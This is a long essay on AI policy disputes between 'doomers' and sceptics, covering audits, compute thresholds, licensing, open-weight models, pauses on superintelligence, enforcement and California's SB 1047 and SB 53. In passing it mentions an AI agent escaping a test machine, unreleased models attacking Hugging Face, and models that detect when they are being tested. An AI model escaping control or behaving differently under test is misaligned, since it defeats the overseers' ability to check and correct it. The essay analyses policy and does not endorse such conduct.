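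An audit rule is much too small to count as an overlapping consensus in Rawls's sense, because he was writing about the basic institutions of a society. But his test of whether each side would keep an arrangement if it gained power is still useful. If Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor could write the law alone, they would presumably keep audits, since they judge a rule by whether it helps even when extreme risk is negligible. Believers with the same power would probably keep audits too, if only to enforce the stricter rules they would add. Support for audits and incident reports therefore looks more stable than a truce. The alliance behind them is less stable, because many believers regard such measures as a first step while some doubters would want to stop there, so the two groups may become opponents once their law passes.

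This disagreement is also partly about facts, so new evidence can change it much faster than a religion changes. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators support an audit rule, 35 because of present harms and 25 because they fear extinction. If new evidence persuades ten of the 25 that extinction is impossible, and they have no other reason to want audits, support falls to 50 and the rule loses its majority. An opponent could get the same result without evidence by offering ten of the 35 a law on children's chatbots in exchange for dropping the audits.

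Rawls adds that agreement on principles is worthless unless people also agree on how to assess evidence. The uncertainty over whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold shows that a law on AI would also need agreement on how to assess evidence.

### The "doomers" and the "ethicists"

*AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (Arnold and Toner, August 2024) described the split among people who wanted AI regulated. Arnold and Toner both worked at the Georgetown centre that later hosted the workshop behind the joint text. They used "doomers" for people who feared extinction and "ethicists" for those who stressed present injustices, such as surveillance and the treatment of data workers. The ethicists regarded existential fears as shoddy thinking or as a trick to distract people from the harm companies were already doing. Many doomers thought present harms trivial compared with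 the catastrophe they expected. Politics widened the gap, because the ethicists' concerns resembled those of the American left, while many doomers were closer to libertarians in the technology industry or to national security hawks.

Arnold and Toner argued that this feud helped the industry, which opposed practical controls whatever the reason for them. They pointed to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen that listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" as "The Enemy". Dozens of AI bills had largely stalled in Congress. Arnold and Toner proposed a common agenda that covered government expertise, better ways to measure AI systems, audits, incident tracking, disclosure and liability.

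Their proposals included having the US government buy certain AI systems only if an outside auditor had certified them, and having it set up a body to supervise AI auditors, like the one that oversees firms auditing public companies' accounts. Arnold and Toner wanted a public system for tracking incidents, with government funding and powers to investigate, like those in aviation.

Two years later, progress on this agenda was uneven. New York had passed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier developers, and the 2025 joint text endorsed several of the same measures. But outside investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic still depended on the companies' consent, and people still disagreed about whether liability could replace regulation. By October 2026, members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills in the current session, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*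 (2026). About half aimed to reduce harm.

The feud also continues. In September 2026, Gary Marcus attacked the doomers as harshly as any ethicist had, though he is not quite an ethicist in Arnold and Toner's sense because he also worries about future systems.

### Whether talk of doom enriches the companies

Marcus accuses the doomers of enriching the companies they fear, and he considers the resulting concentration of power highly dangerous in itself. He thinks the movement has raised perhaps close to a billion dollars, and says its safety work has produced no solution to the core problem that has been shown to work.

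There is good evidence that people who feared AI helped to build the industry. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also helped to set up research centres on AI safety, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. There is much less evidence for Marcus's claim that investors hand over billions more after every warning. He does not compare investment before and after warnings, and the commercial success of chatbots is a simpler explanation for the investment. If talk of extinction were so good for business, investors should welcome it, but Andreessen, a prominent technology investor, called it an enemy.

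Marcus accepts that at least some company insiders are sincere. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) argue in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that a self-serving warning can still be true. A doubter doesn't need to know the insiders' motives to support an independent audit. If companies exaggerate their models' powers to attract investors, an auditor can show that too.

### Whether large companies want rules that burden rivals

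Some rules protect large companies from competition. If reporting costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it on reports, while a start-up with $20 million spends a quarter. In *AI Risks*, published on Schneier on Security in 2023, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders accused Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta of calling for regulation to gain this kind of protection. But they also noted that large American companies had asked the European Union to exempt their general-purpose models from its tightest rules. Companies that wanted costly rules to keep rivals out would have had less reason to ask for an exemption.

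Lobbying has grown quickly, though the totals are weak evidence of what companies want. Eleven technology companies and their trade associations spent a combined $20 million in the first three months of 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). POGO found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same period, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

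A large lobbying budget doesn't show that a company opposes regulation. American lobbying reports list the subjects a company discussed, but they don't have to state which side it took. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a *Financial Times* article, describes AI companies as trying to limit regulation. It also reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI $2.22 million. Anthropic, however, has asked for stronger rules than most of its competitors want.

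According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million before the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that don't disclose their donors.

Two rival networks did much of the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another of its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public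 First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

The larger network, with money from OpenAI's president, worked to keep regulation light, so the leading companies do not share a plan to burden their rivals with rules. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit that wants more oversight, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Public First's spending contradicts him. The suspicion of seeking rules for commercial advantage fits Anthropic better, since it stands to gain from stricter ones. Sincere concern would lead to the same donations, though, and campaign filings cannot reveal Anthropic's motive. Either way, a company that helps choose its own regulators has a conflict of interest, even when it asks for strict rules.

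Both networks got less from their spending than they hoped. In June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running in a Democratic primary in New York. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline."

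Arnold and Toner had warned that advocates of regulation would be swept aside unless they united. The industry failed to sweep them aside in 2026, but unity was probably not the main reason. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. By late October, Sledge had found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, apparently because the PACs realised how unpopular AI had become. Many people who were angry about electricity bills or jobs may never have heard of the feud.

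### Lending the other side credibility

Some people avoid joint campaigns because they don't want to make the other side respectable. A researcher who studies biased hiring software may worry that a shared letter will make extinction sound plausible, while someone who fears extinction may worry that the letter will make the public see AI as an ordinary consumer problem. The Schneier on Security essay shows how association can hurt. It criticises people who fear extinction partly by citing Elon Musk's reported views on who should have children and who should vote, which have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Yet Schneier and Sanders also argue that people who fear AI might kill them in future should demand that it not exploit them now, and they name transparency as something the left and right can both support.

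In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading about existential risk made it slightly more believable but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which suggests that the first worry is only half right. A researcher who studies bias may therefore lose less by signing a joint text than they expect. Marcus recommended Anthony Aguirre's rule for the most capable systems in the same autumn that he attacked the doomers, which shows that mistrust need not prevent agreement on a text.

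Allies who support a law for different reasons can reduce conflict by leaving those reasons out of the text. Sunstein notes that officials who decide together may each bargain to have their own rationale included. A law on incident reports, for example, can define an incident and set a reporting deadline without mentioning extinction or discrimination, so nobody has to endorse a forecast to vote for it.

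A law that requires incident reports without saying what they are for is hard to apply. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test machine, affects no other system, and is back under control within a minute. A legislator who wanted reports so that victims could repair their systems would see nothing to report, because there was no victim. One who wanted early warning of lost control might think it the most important incident of the year. The regulator would have to choose between these two purposes.

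## Where the agreement ends: thresholds, licences, open models and pauses

Two people can agree that some regulation is better than none and still want very different amounts of it. Suppose AI laws are rated from 0, for no law, to 10, for a ban on all new frontier models. A doubter wants a 3, a believer wants a 9, and each prefers whichever option is closer to their ideal. The doubter would prefer any law below 6 to no law, but would prefer no law to anything above 6, because 6 is as far from 3 as 0 is. The believer would prefer any law to none. Both would tell a pollster that they want regulation, but they would disagree about every increase from 3 to 9.

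The disclosure, audits and reporting that both camps endorsed in Asterisk are relatively light forms of regulation. How much further a law goes depends largely on five choices: whom it covers, whether developers need permission, how it treats open-weight models, whether it halts some development, and who enforces it.

### Whom the rule covers

Hardly anyone wants the law to impose the same duties on a student's project as on OpenAI's next model, so it needs a threshold. Each of the four usual thresholds misses some systems the law is meant to cover.

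| Threshold | Main advantage | What it can miss | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Developers know before they start whether the rule applies | Efficient models, and the combined power of many copies | Dario Amodei, to decide which models need testing |
| Revenue | Spares start-ups the paperwork | A rich laboratory with few customers | People who worry most about small companies |
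| Capability | Follows the danger itself | Abilities that testers fail to find | Supporters of if-then rules |
| Use | Fits existing law on medicine, finance and so on | Harm by models that nobody has released | Andrew Ng and Milton Mueller |

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed compulsory outside tests for every model above a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) objected to this kind of threshold, criticising the EU's AI Act and Joe Biden's executive order for setting arbitrary limits based purely on computing power instead of risk.

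Such limits also go out of date. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months. In a little over two years, a developer could use only 10²⁵ operations to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ today, and a limit fixed at 10²⁶ would not cover the new model. Limits on training computation also do not account for how many copies of a model run together, which mattered a good deal in the attack on Hugging Face.

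A capability threshold avoids these problems but is circular, because somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law requires a test. Amodei's proposal addresses this with two thresholds. Computing power determines which models need testing, and the test results determine whether the government may stop a release. Beier and MacCarthy's complaint is therefore weaker against his plan than against a law that treats every large model as dangerous.

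In July, Beier and MacCarthy wanted the law to apply to whoever provides a model to the public. They thought separate rules for developers and deployers would let companies pass responsibility back and forth, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are both. But their definition would not have covered the unreleased models that attacked Hugging Face, and by the autumn they were asking for rules on development too.

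The choice depends partly on what a person fears. Someone worried about biased hiring software doesn't care how much computing power went into it, while someone worried that a model will escape during testing needs a rule that applies before anyone uses it. The wording of either kind of rule may also become outdated. A commentator in Lawfare warned that the definitions in many state and federal bills might not fit future models, and noted that Amodei wants to spare smaller companies that are not working at the frontier.

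### Permission and the burden of proof

A disclosure rule lets a developer release a model as long as it publishes what it knows, while licensing forbids release until an authority approves. A government can also take a middle course, leaving developers free to release by default but keeping the power to stop a model it finds dangerous.

The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. For example, developers might finish 20 models in a year. Tests might show that 12 are safe and one is dangerous but be inconclusive for the other seven, one of which is also dangerous. Under a disclosure rule, all 20 can go on sale. If the government can block a model but has to show that it is dangerous, 19 go on sale, including one that is dangerous. If developers have to show that their models are safe, only 12 go on sale, and six harmless models are held back along with the two dangerous ones.

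If each delay to a harmless model costs $2 billion, the stricter system costs $12 billion more than the power to block. It is worth having only if the dangerous model it stops would have done more damage than that. Someone who expects a bad computer break-in might reject the stricter system, while someone who expects an engineered pandemic would accept it.

Amodei has moved along this range. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that serious dangers were possible but not what form they would take, so a detailed law might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic therefore asked for transparency first. By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough to regulate AI models like aircraft, with the government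 able to block or reverse a release. He wanted that power to cover only his four risks, with protection against political favouritism.

Comparing AI testing to aircraft inspection makes AI testing look more reliable than it is. Engineers know a lot about why planes crash, so inspectors can check for those causes. Nobody has a similar list of the causes of failure in AI models, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

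Beier and MacCarthy would go further and require a licence for every frontier model, with audits by approved outside bodies. But once a developer submitted its audit, the government would have a set period to object, after which the licence would count as granted. American merger law works similarly. The time limit protects developers from an agency that never answers, but it also means that an understaffed agency could license a dangerous model without reading the audit. Someone who believes the extreme risk forecasts would find that hard to accept. Anthony Aguirre's wording, which Marcus endorsed in the autumn, avoids this problem because developers of the most capable systems would have to demonstrate control before they could proceed.

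Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose licensing. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they responded to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary government action. They fear that requiring permission to release a model would grow into control over what researchers may publish. They therefore ask advocates of such action to say in advance where they would stop, including whether they would also restrict open models, require approval for every release, or limit researchers' movement between countries.

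Their historical example is a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped with a crime. The case supports their worry about first drafts, but also shows that legislators can narrow a rule before they pass it.

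### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, the developer has published, so anyone can run and alter it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, fix a fault or cut off a customer. It can do none of this with copies of published weights that other people hold, and users can retrain those copies to remove the safeguards. People who favour non-proliferation rely heavily on this loss of control. A government that has been too cautious can allow publication later, but it cannot undo publication.

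Narayanan and Kapoor think that trying to stop the spread of dangerous AI abilities would fail and do damage. The effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It worked as well as it did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck, since the main techniques are well known and rival states can match the best models within months. Export controls on chips, which they consider a modest measure, cannot keep dangerous abilities from spreading for long.

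To gain more than a few months, a government would have to restrict open models and also limit who could use hosted ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would concentrate power and leave society with a single line of defence. One discovery that made training much cheaper could break it, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared. They prefer to spread defences across society, and cite the example of programs that have for years searched software for flaws faster than any human can. Anyone can download these tools, yet defenders have benefited from them more than attackers have, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

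Either argument can be right, depending on what other developers do. Suppose that publishing a model brings $10 billion a year in benefits, but the model has a 5% chance of having a dangerous ability, which attackers would use to do $500 billion of damage over the five years it takes to build defences. The expected damage is $25 billion. If any danger would come to light within a year, the developer clearly does better to keep the model on its own servers for that year first, because this avoids nearly all of the expected damage and gives up only about $10 billion in benefits.

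Now suppose that a competitor will publish an equally capable model in three months. Waiting then postpones the damage by only three months out of five years, which saves $1.25 billion but gives up $2.5 billion in benefits, so publishing at once is better. The fact that nobody can recall published weights is therefore a strong reason for caution when a model is well ahead of every open one, but a weak one when others are about to publish something similar. It is also a reason to want an agreement that covers foreign developers, because one country's restraint achieves little if another country's companies publish.

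A developer can also decide how open to make each model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on a rigorous risk assessment rather than ideology or commercial pressure. It also finds that developers have no widely accepted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model, so a law that required an assessment would first have to define what counts as passing.

Resilience, the alternative to non-proliferation, has its own weakness because it requires legislators to fund defences, agencies to cooperate, and hospitals and small towns to act on warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the US government is not known for competence at this and has done little so far. They also concede that attackers can use a new AI ability at once, without the slow reorganisation that delays AI's effects on the economy. During the internet's early years, 15-year-olds brought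 down major websites before defenders caught up.

Resilience has a better chance of working against biological attacks. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether or not AI supplied the plan. People who believe the extreme forecasts can support these measures too. RAND, the American research organisation, concludes that resilience becomes more important as AI risk becomes more severe. Sceptics and believers disagree about whether resilience is enough on its own, and those who fear an AI that kills everyone will say it isn't.

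### Pausing or prohibiting superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the statement calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports doing so. The institute's 2023 letter had called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, whereas the 2025 statement set no end date and did not restrict ordinary AI.

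More than 32,000 people signed the statement within days. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who had served Barack Obama and Joe Biden. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported that five signatories were Nobel laureates. One of them was Daron Acemoglu, who doubts that AI will soon raise productivity much. His doubts are compatible with signing, since a person can think superintelligence unlikely and still object to companies trying to build it without public consent.

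Two prominent critics were Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy at the White House earlier that year, and Sriram Krishnan, who was still an adviser there. Mowshowitz set out their objections and his replies in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Krishnan called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Ball argued that nobody could enforce the prohibition without a global body powerful enough to be a danger itself. He also objected to the safety condition, because he could not see how researchers could ever show that a superintelligence was safe without continuing existing research.

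Mowshowitz, who signed, replied that the statement expressed a goal and left the method open. He added that many of its critics don't expect superintelligence for years, so a ban on superintelligence alone should barely affect them in the meantime. The physicist Max Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters did not need to define "child" or "labour" before saying it was wrong.

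Ball answered that child labour is far easier to regulate, because an inspector can check a child's age, but nobody can be sure beforehand which training run will produce a superintelligence. A cautious regulator would have to stop some runs that would not have produced one, so even a doubter who thinks superintelligence is impossible could have ordinary research blocked. Marcus raised the same measurement difficulty when he rejected the Sanders-Casar ban. Narayanan and Kapoor have a more basic objection to such a law, since they think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent.

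By September 2026 more people were asking for a slower pace, but they meant different things by it. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". At the UN that month, world leaders called for pacing and coordination. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this but said the situation urgently needed practical solutions. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a pledge promoted by online creators with more than 300 million subscribers, called for a global slowdown through international agreements.

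Leicht (2026) argued in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knew what pacing meant. He thought a pause would be a blunder if progress later resumed in worse conditions. Pacing sounded better to him because a government could allow faster development when security was good and slow it down when institutions were falling behind. But he warned that without a definition, opponents would attack measures that supporters did not want, and supporters would promise benefits that no actual rule would deliver.

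One of two fairly concrete versions is a speed limit on AI self-improvement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists it among Amodei's principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a trial of the idea. If a company produces a new internal model every 60 days and cannot begin the next until it can use the last one for research, the wait stretches each cycle to 74 days and slows progress by about 19%. The effect would be smaller if older models could do much of the research.

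The other version makes a pause depend on a test. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that when a model fails an evaluation for dangerous abilities, its developer should stop certain work and notify other developers, who would stop related work. They would all resume after studying the problem and putting safeguards in place. Like other if-then rules, this suits doubters who expect models to pass. It satisfies believers less, because the pause comes only after a developer has built a dangerous model, and only if the test detects the danger.

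Some people who accept the case for slowing down distrust the companies that make it. Ben Thompson, the technology analyst who writes *Stratechery*, argues in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) that the leading companies may be sincere about pacing but would also gain strategically from the extra time. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they worry that some people's motive is to preserve existing jobs and institutions for their own sake. They cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

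### Who enforces the rules

Amodei compared the outside evaluators he wants inside AI companies to bank supervisors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, agreed with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked why the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei deplored and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds a problem at Anthropic can publish it or leave, but cannot fine anyone.

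Amodei wants governments to require such evaluators at every frontier company, so the criticism applies mainly to the voluntary stage. His June essay offers two options for testing before release. A government agency could run the tests itself, or it could authorise and inspect private testers. Private testers could hire specialists faster and pay them more. But if developers choose their own testers, a tester who fails too many models will lose customers, so the government has to inspect closely enough to keep testers from being lenient.

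Beier and MacCarthy are more afraid of the executive branch. They use "kill switch" for the export-control powers that the Trump administration used against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026. If officials can still block models by letter, they argue, a new law will make little difference, because the administration will bypass it when that suits its short-term aims. They want a neutral technical agency to set the standards for audits. Congress would set the overall policy, hold export controls to the same standards as the rest of the system, and provide civil and criminal penalties. They care so much about who may act and on what grounds because they want stricter regulation but distrust the regulator.

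International enforcement raises the question of trust again. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* criticises Amodei's plan to begin with democratic countries. It recommends involving the UN and giving a body with wider legitimacy the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, if necessary, restrict them. Such a body would be harder to dismiss as a Western club. But it would need the consent of the United States, which has rejected global governance of AI, and it would resemble the powerful global authority that Ball fears.

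Some doubters would rely mainly on courts. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison between lawsuits and rules made in advance. Lawsuits work better when companies know more about their risks than officials do, and AI developers know far more about their models than any agency does. Lawsuits also cost little when nothing goes wrong. But Shavell favoured rules where victims may never sue or a company cannot pay for the damage, and both problems limit lawsuits over AI.

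A legislature could combine the two by making developers insure themselves for, say, $50 billion, which would give the insurer a reason to inspect their safety practices. This might work well for break-ins and other accidents that happen often enough for an insurer to set a price. It would work badly for extreme risks, which have no such record, and no court could award damages after human extinction. Liability is therefore a useful supplement to advance rules, but it can replace them only for someone who is confident that the worst outcomes will not happen. Beier and MacCarthy report that business customers want AI providers to be liable when failures of security or control harm them.

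### Whether too little regulation is worse than too much

When in doubt about any of these choices, many believers favour the stricter rule. Katja Grace, a founder of the research group AI Impacts, wrote in November that the stakes of overregulation are "minuscule compared to the stakes of underregulating" (*Live disagreements with people around me*, 2026). She argued that a badly designed rule would usually just slow AI down, so its harm would be comparatively small too. She compared those who worry about a permanent stop to someone on fire who won't let others put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She did not expect a stop to last extremely long, because people would not forget such a valuable technology.

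Delaying AI can also lead to deaths, so the size of the stakes doesn't settle whether to pause. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 20 million more deaths, or 0.25% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay is then worth it only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. By that count, someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a year of work could remove a tenth of it should accept the delay, while someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should refuse it even if it would remove the risk entirely.

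Doubters who expect clinical trials and slow-moving hospitals to hold AI back for decades cannot also claim that a year's delay in training new models would lead to 20 million deaths. By their own account, most of the cures AI makes possible would arrive at about the same time either way. A delay looks most harmful to people who expect AI to be extremely powerful soon, and many of them also expect it to be extremely dangerous.

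A stronger reply, from Narayanan and Kapoor, is that bad rules can do worse than slow AI down. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. A rule that concentrates control of AI, or leads governments to neglect other defences, could increase the risk of catastrophe. Overregulation would then cause the same kind of harm as underregulation, and Grace could no longer treat that harm as negligible. Her argument is strongest for measures that only cause delay, and much weaker for a regime that gives a government or a few companies lasting control over the technology.

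The historical evidence on whether such controls last is mixed. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed most of the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. That supports Grace's view that societies return to useful technologies. But Narayanan and Kapoor also note that bombings after the invention of dynamite helped to expand the FBI's surveillance, and nuclear power took decades to recover from its accidents. A five-year delay to encryption would have been harmful, though probably not disastrous, whereas people who accept the extreme forecasts think the same delay to superintelligence could save everyone.

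### Which disagreements evidence could settle

If everyone agreed on the probability of catastrophe, some of these disputes would shrink, but others would hardly change. The table separates what research could show from what people would still have to decide.

| Choice | What evidence could help settle | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How well computing power predicts dangerous abilities | How much burden start-ups should carry for public safety |
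| Permission | How often tests miss a dangerous model | Whether people should need approval to publish software |
| Open models | How quickly open models catch up with closed ones | Whether a few companies should control the most powerful models |
| Pause | Whether extra time leads to progress on alignment | How much risk people may accept on behalf of others |
| Enforcement | How strict auditors are when developers pay them | Whether officials or executives are more likely to abuse power |

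Ben Thompson has stated the disagreement about values unusually clearly. Reece (2026) quotes him as finding a national or global regulatory regime on intelligence so off-putting that he would "rather roll the dice". Thompson added, "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well." He would be more comfortable with that view if he thought the danger was smaller, but a higher estimate would not necessarily change his mind. Someone who believes the extreme forecasts can answer that he is rolling the dice for eight billion other people, many of whom would choose differently. In the Future of Life Institute's own polling, 64% of respondents agreed with the Statement on Superintelligence and 5% supported the status quo. The question did not mention a global regulator, so the result doesn't show that people would accept the kind of regime Thompson opposes.

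Experts in both camps distrust companies or governments, and this affects which rules they support. Marcus doubts the extinction forecasts but distrusts the companies even more, so he supports stricter control of the most capable systems than many other sceptics do. Amodei takes the risk of extinction seriously but also fears that a government with powerful AI could spy on its citizens or seize power, so he wants its authority to block models to be narrowly limited. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about government control over research, but their own programme depends on the government getting better at ordinary work, such as funding hospital security and passing on warnings.

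## What happened when frontier AI laws were negotiated

Since 2024, lawmakers have considered most of the measures that both doubters and believers support. California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier developers, the European Union wrote a code of practice, and Congress repeatedly considered overriding state laws. The drafts are public, so anyone can check which clauses were kept.

### SB 1047 in California

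State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The first version relied on a "positive safety determination", which Foley's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes as a reasonable belief that a model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, even after later modifications. The March 2024 version would also have created a state body to oversee the development of such models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

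Legislators softened the bill over the summer. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required developers to take "reasonable care", the standard in ordinary negligence cases. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, developers needed strong cybersecurity, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million of damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

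Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill and called it a bare minimum. Yann LeCun said it was based on an illusion of existential risk, and Andrew Ng objected that it regulated a technology instead of its applications. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet dataset helped start the deep learning boom, argued in *Fortune* that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models, hamper open-source work and deprive universities of models to study. She also objected that it did nothing about bias or deepfakes. Gary Marcus wanted Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, though he thought it far from sufficient.

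Some of these objections fit the final bill better than others. The shutdown duty covered only models "controlled by a developer", although critics often attacked it as a "kill switch" that no open-source developer could provide for copies on other people's computers. The stronger objection concerned another clause, which barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a "derivative" would cause critical harm. Derivatives included some copies that other people had modified, so a company that published its weights would have had to judge in advance what strangers might do with them. Li's worry about open models was therefore reasonable even after the amendments.

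Experts who feared a catastrophe mostly supported the bill and those who dismissed one mostly opposed it, with Marcus as the main exception. The bill's fate is harder to explain by forecasts. It passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it, as had Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. Anthropic, after obtaining amendments, had told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

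Newsom did not dismiss the danger in his veto message. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted a law to consider where people used a system. These are respectable arguments, but a year later he signed a law that had the same computing threshold and did not consider how people used the model. The threshold therefore can't have been the decisive problem. His main objection was more likely to the duties that the later law left out.

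### The expert report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li and other experts would advise the state. She led a working group with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Rishi Bommasani helped write, appeared in June 2025. It recommended transparency, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It also advised legislators not to rely on computing power alone when deciding whom to regulate.

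In a draft that March, the group wrote that they were unsure whether people who speculate about the most extreme risks were right, but that if they were, the consequences of doing nothing would be extremely serious. This is the expected-cost argument for precautions that impose little burden, and it came from a group whose best-known member, Li, had opposed SB 1047. Li had helped write recommendations that she could support without endorsing an extreme forecast, and they left out the bill's ban on releasing risky models.

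Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the report, and its findings credit the working group with "sound principles". The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* lists the sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, a mix of economic policy and AI safety groups. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate gave its final approval by 29 to 8, almost the same margin as for SB 1047. The weaker bill therefore did not win over many senators, but it did win over the governor, who signed it on 29 September 2025.

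The law, whose full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but places most duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, when they use outside evaluators and how they protect model weights. Each company writes its own commitments, but the attorney general can fine it for breaking them, whereas the frameworks of earlier years were voluntary. The risk of fines also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

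The bill's supporters gave up a good deal to get Newsom's signature. The law has no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, no shutdown requirement, no supervisory board, no audit requirement, and no requirement that cloud providers identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* notes that earlier proposals had included both audits and a "kill switch". Developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a company can comply by disclosing that it used none.

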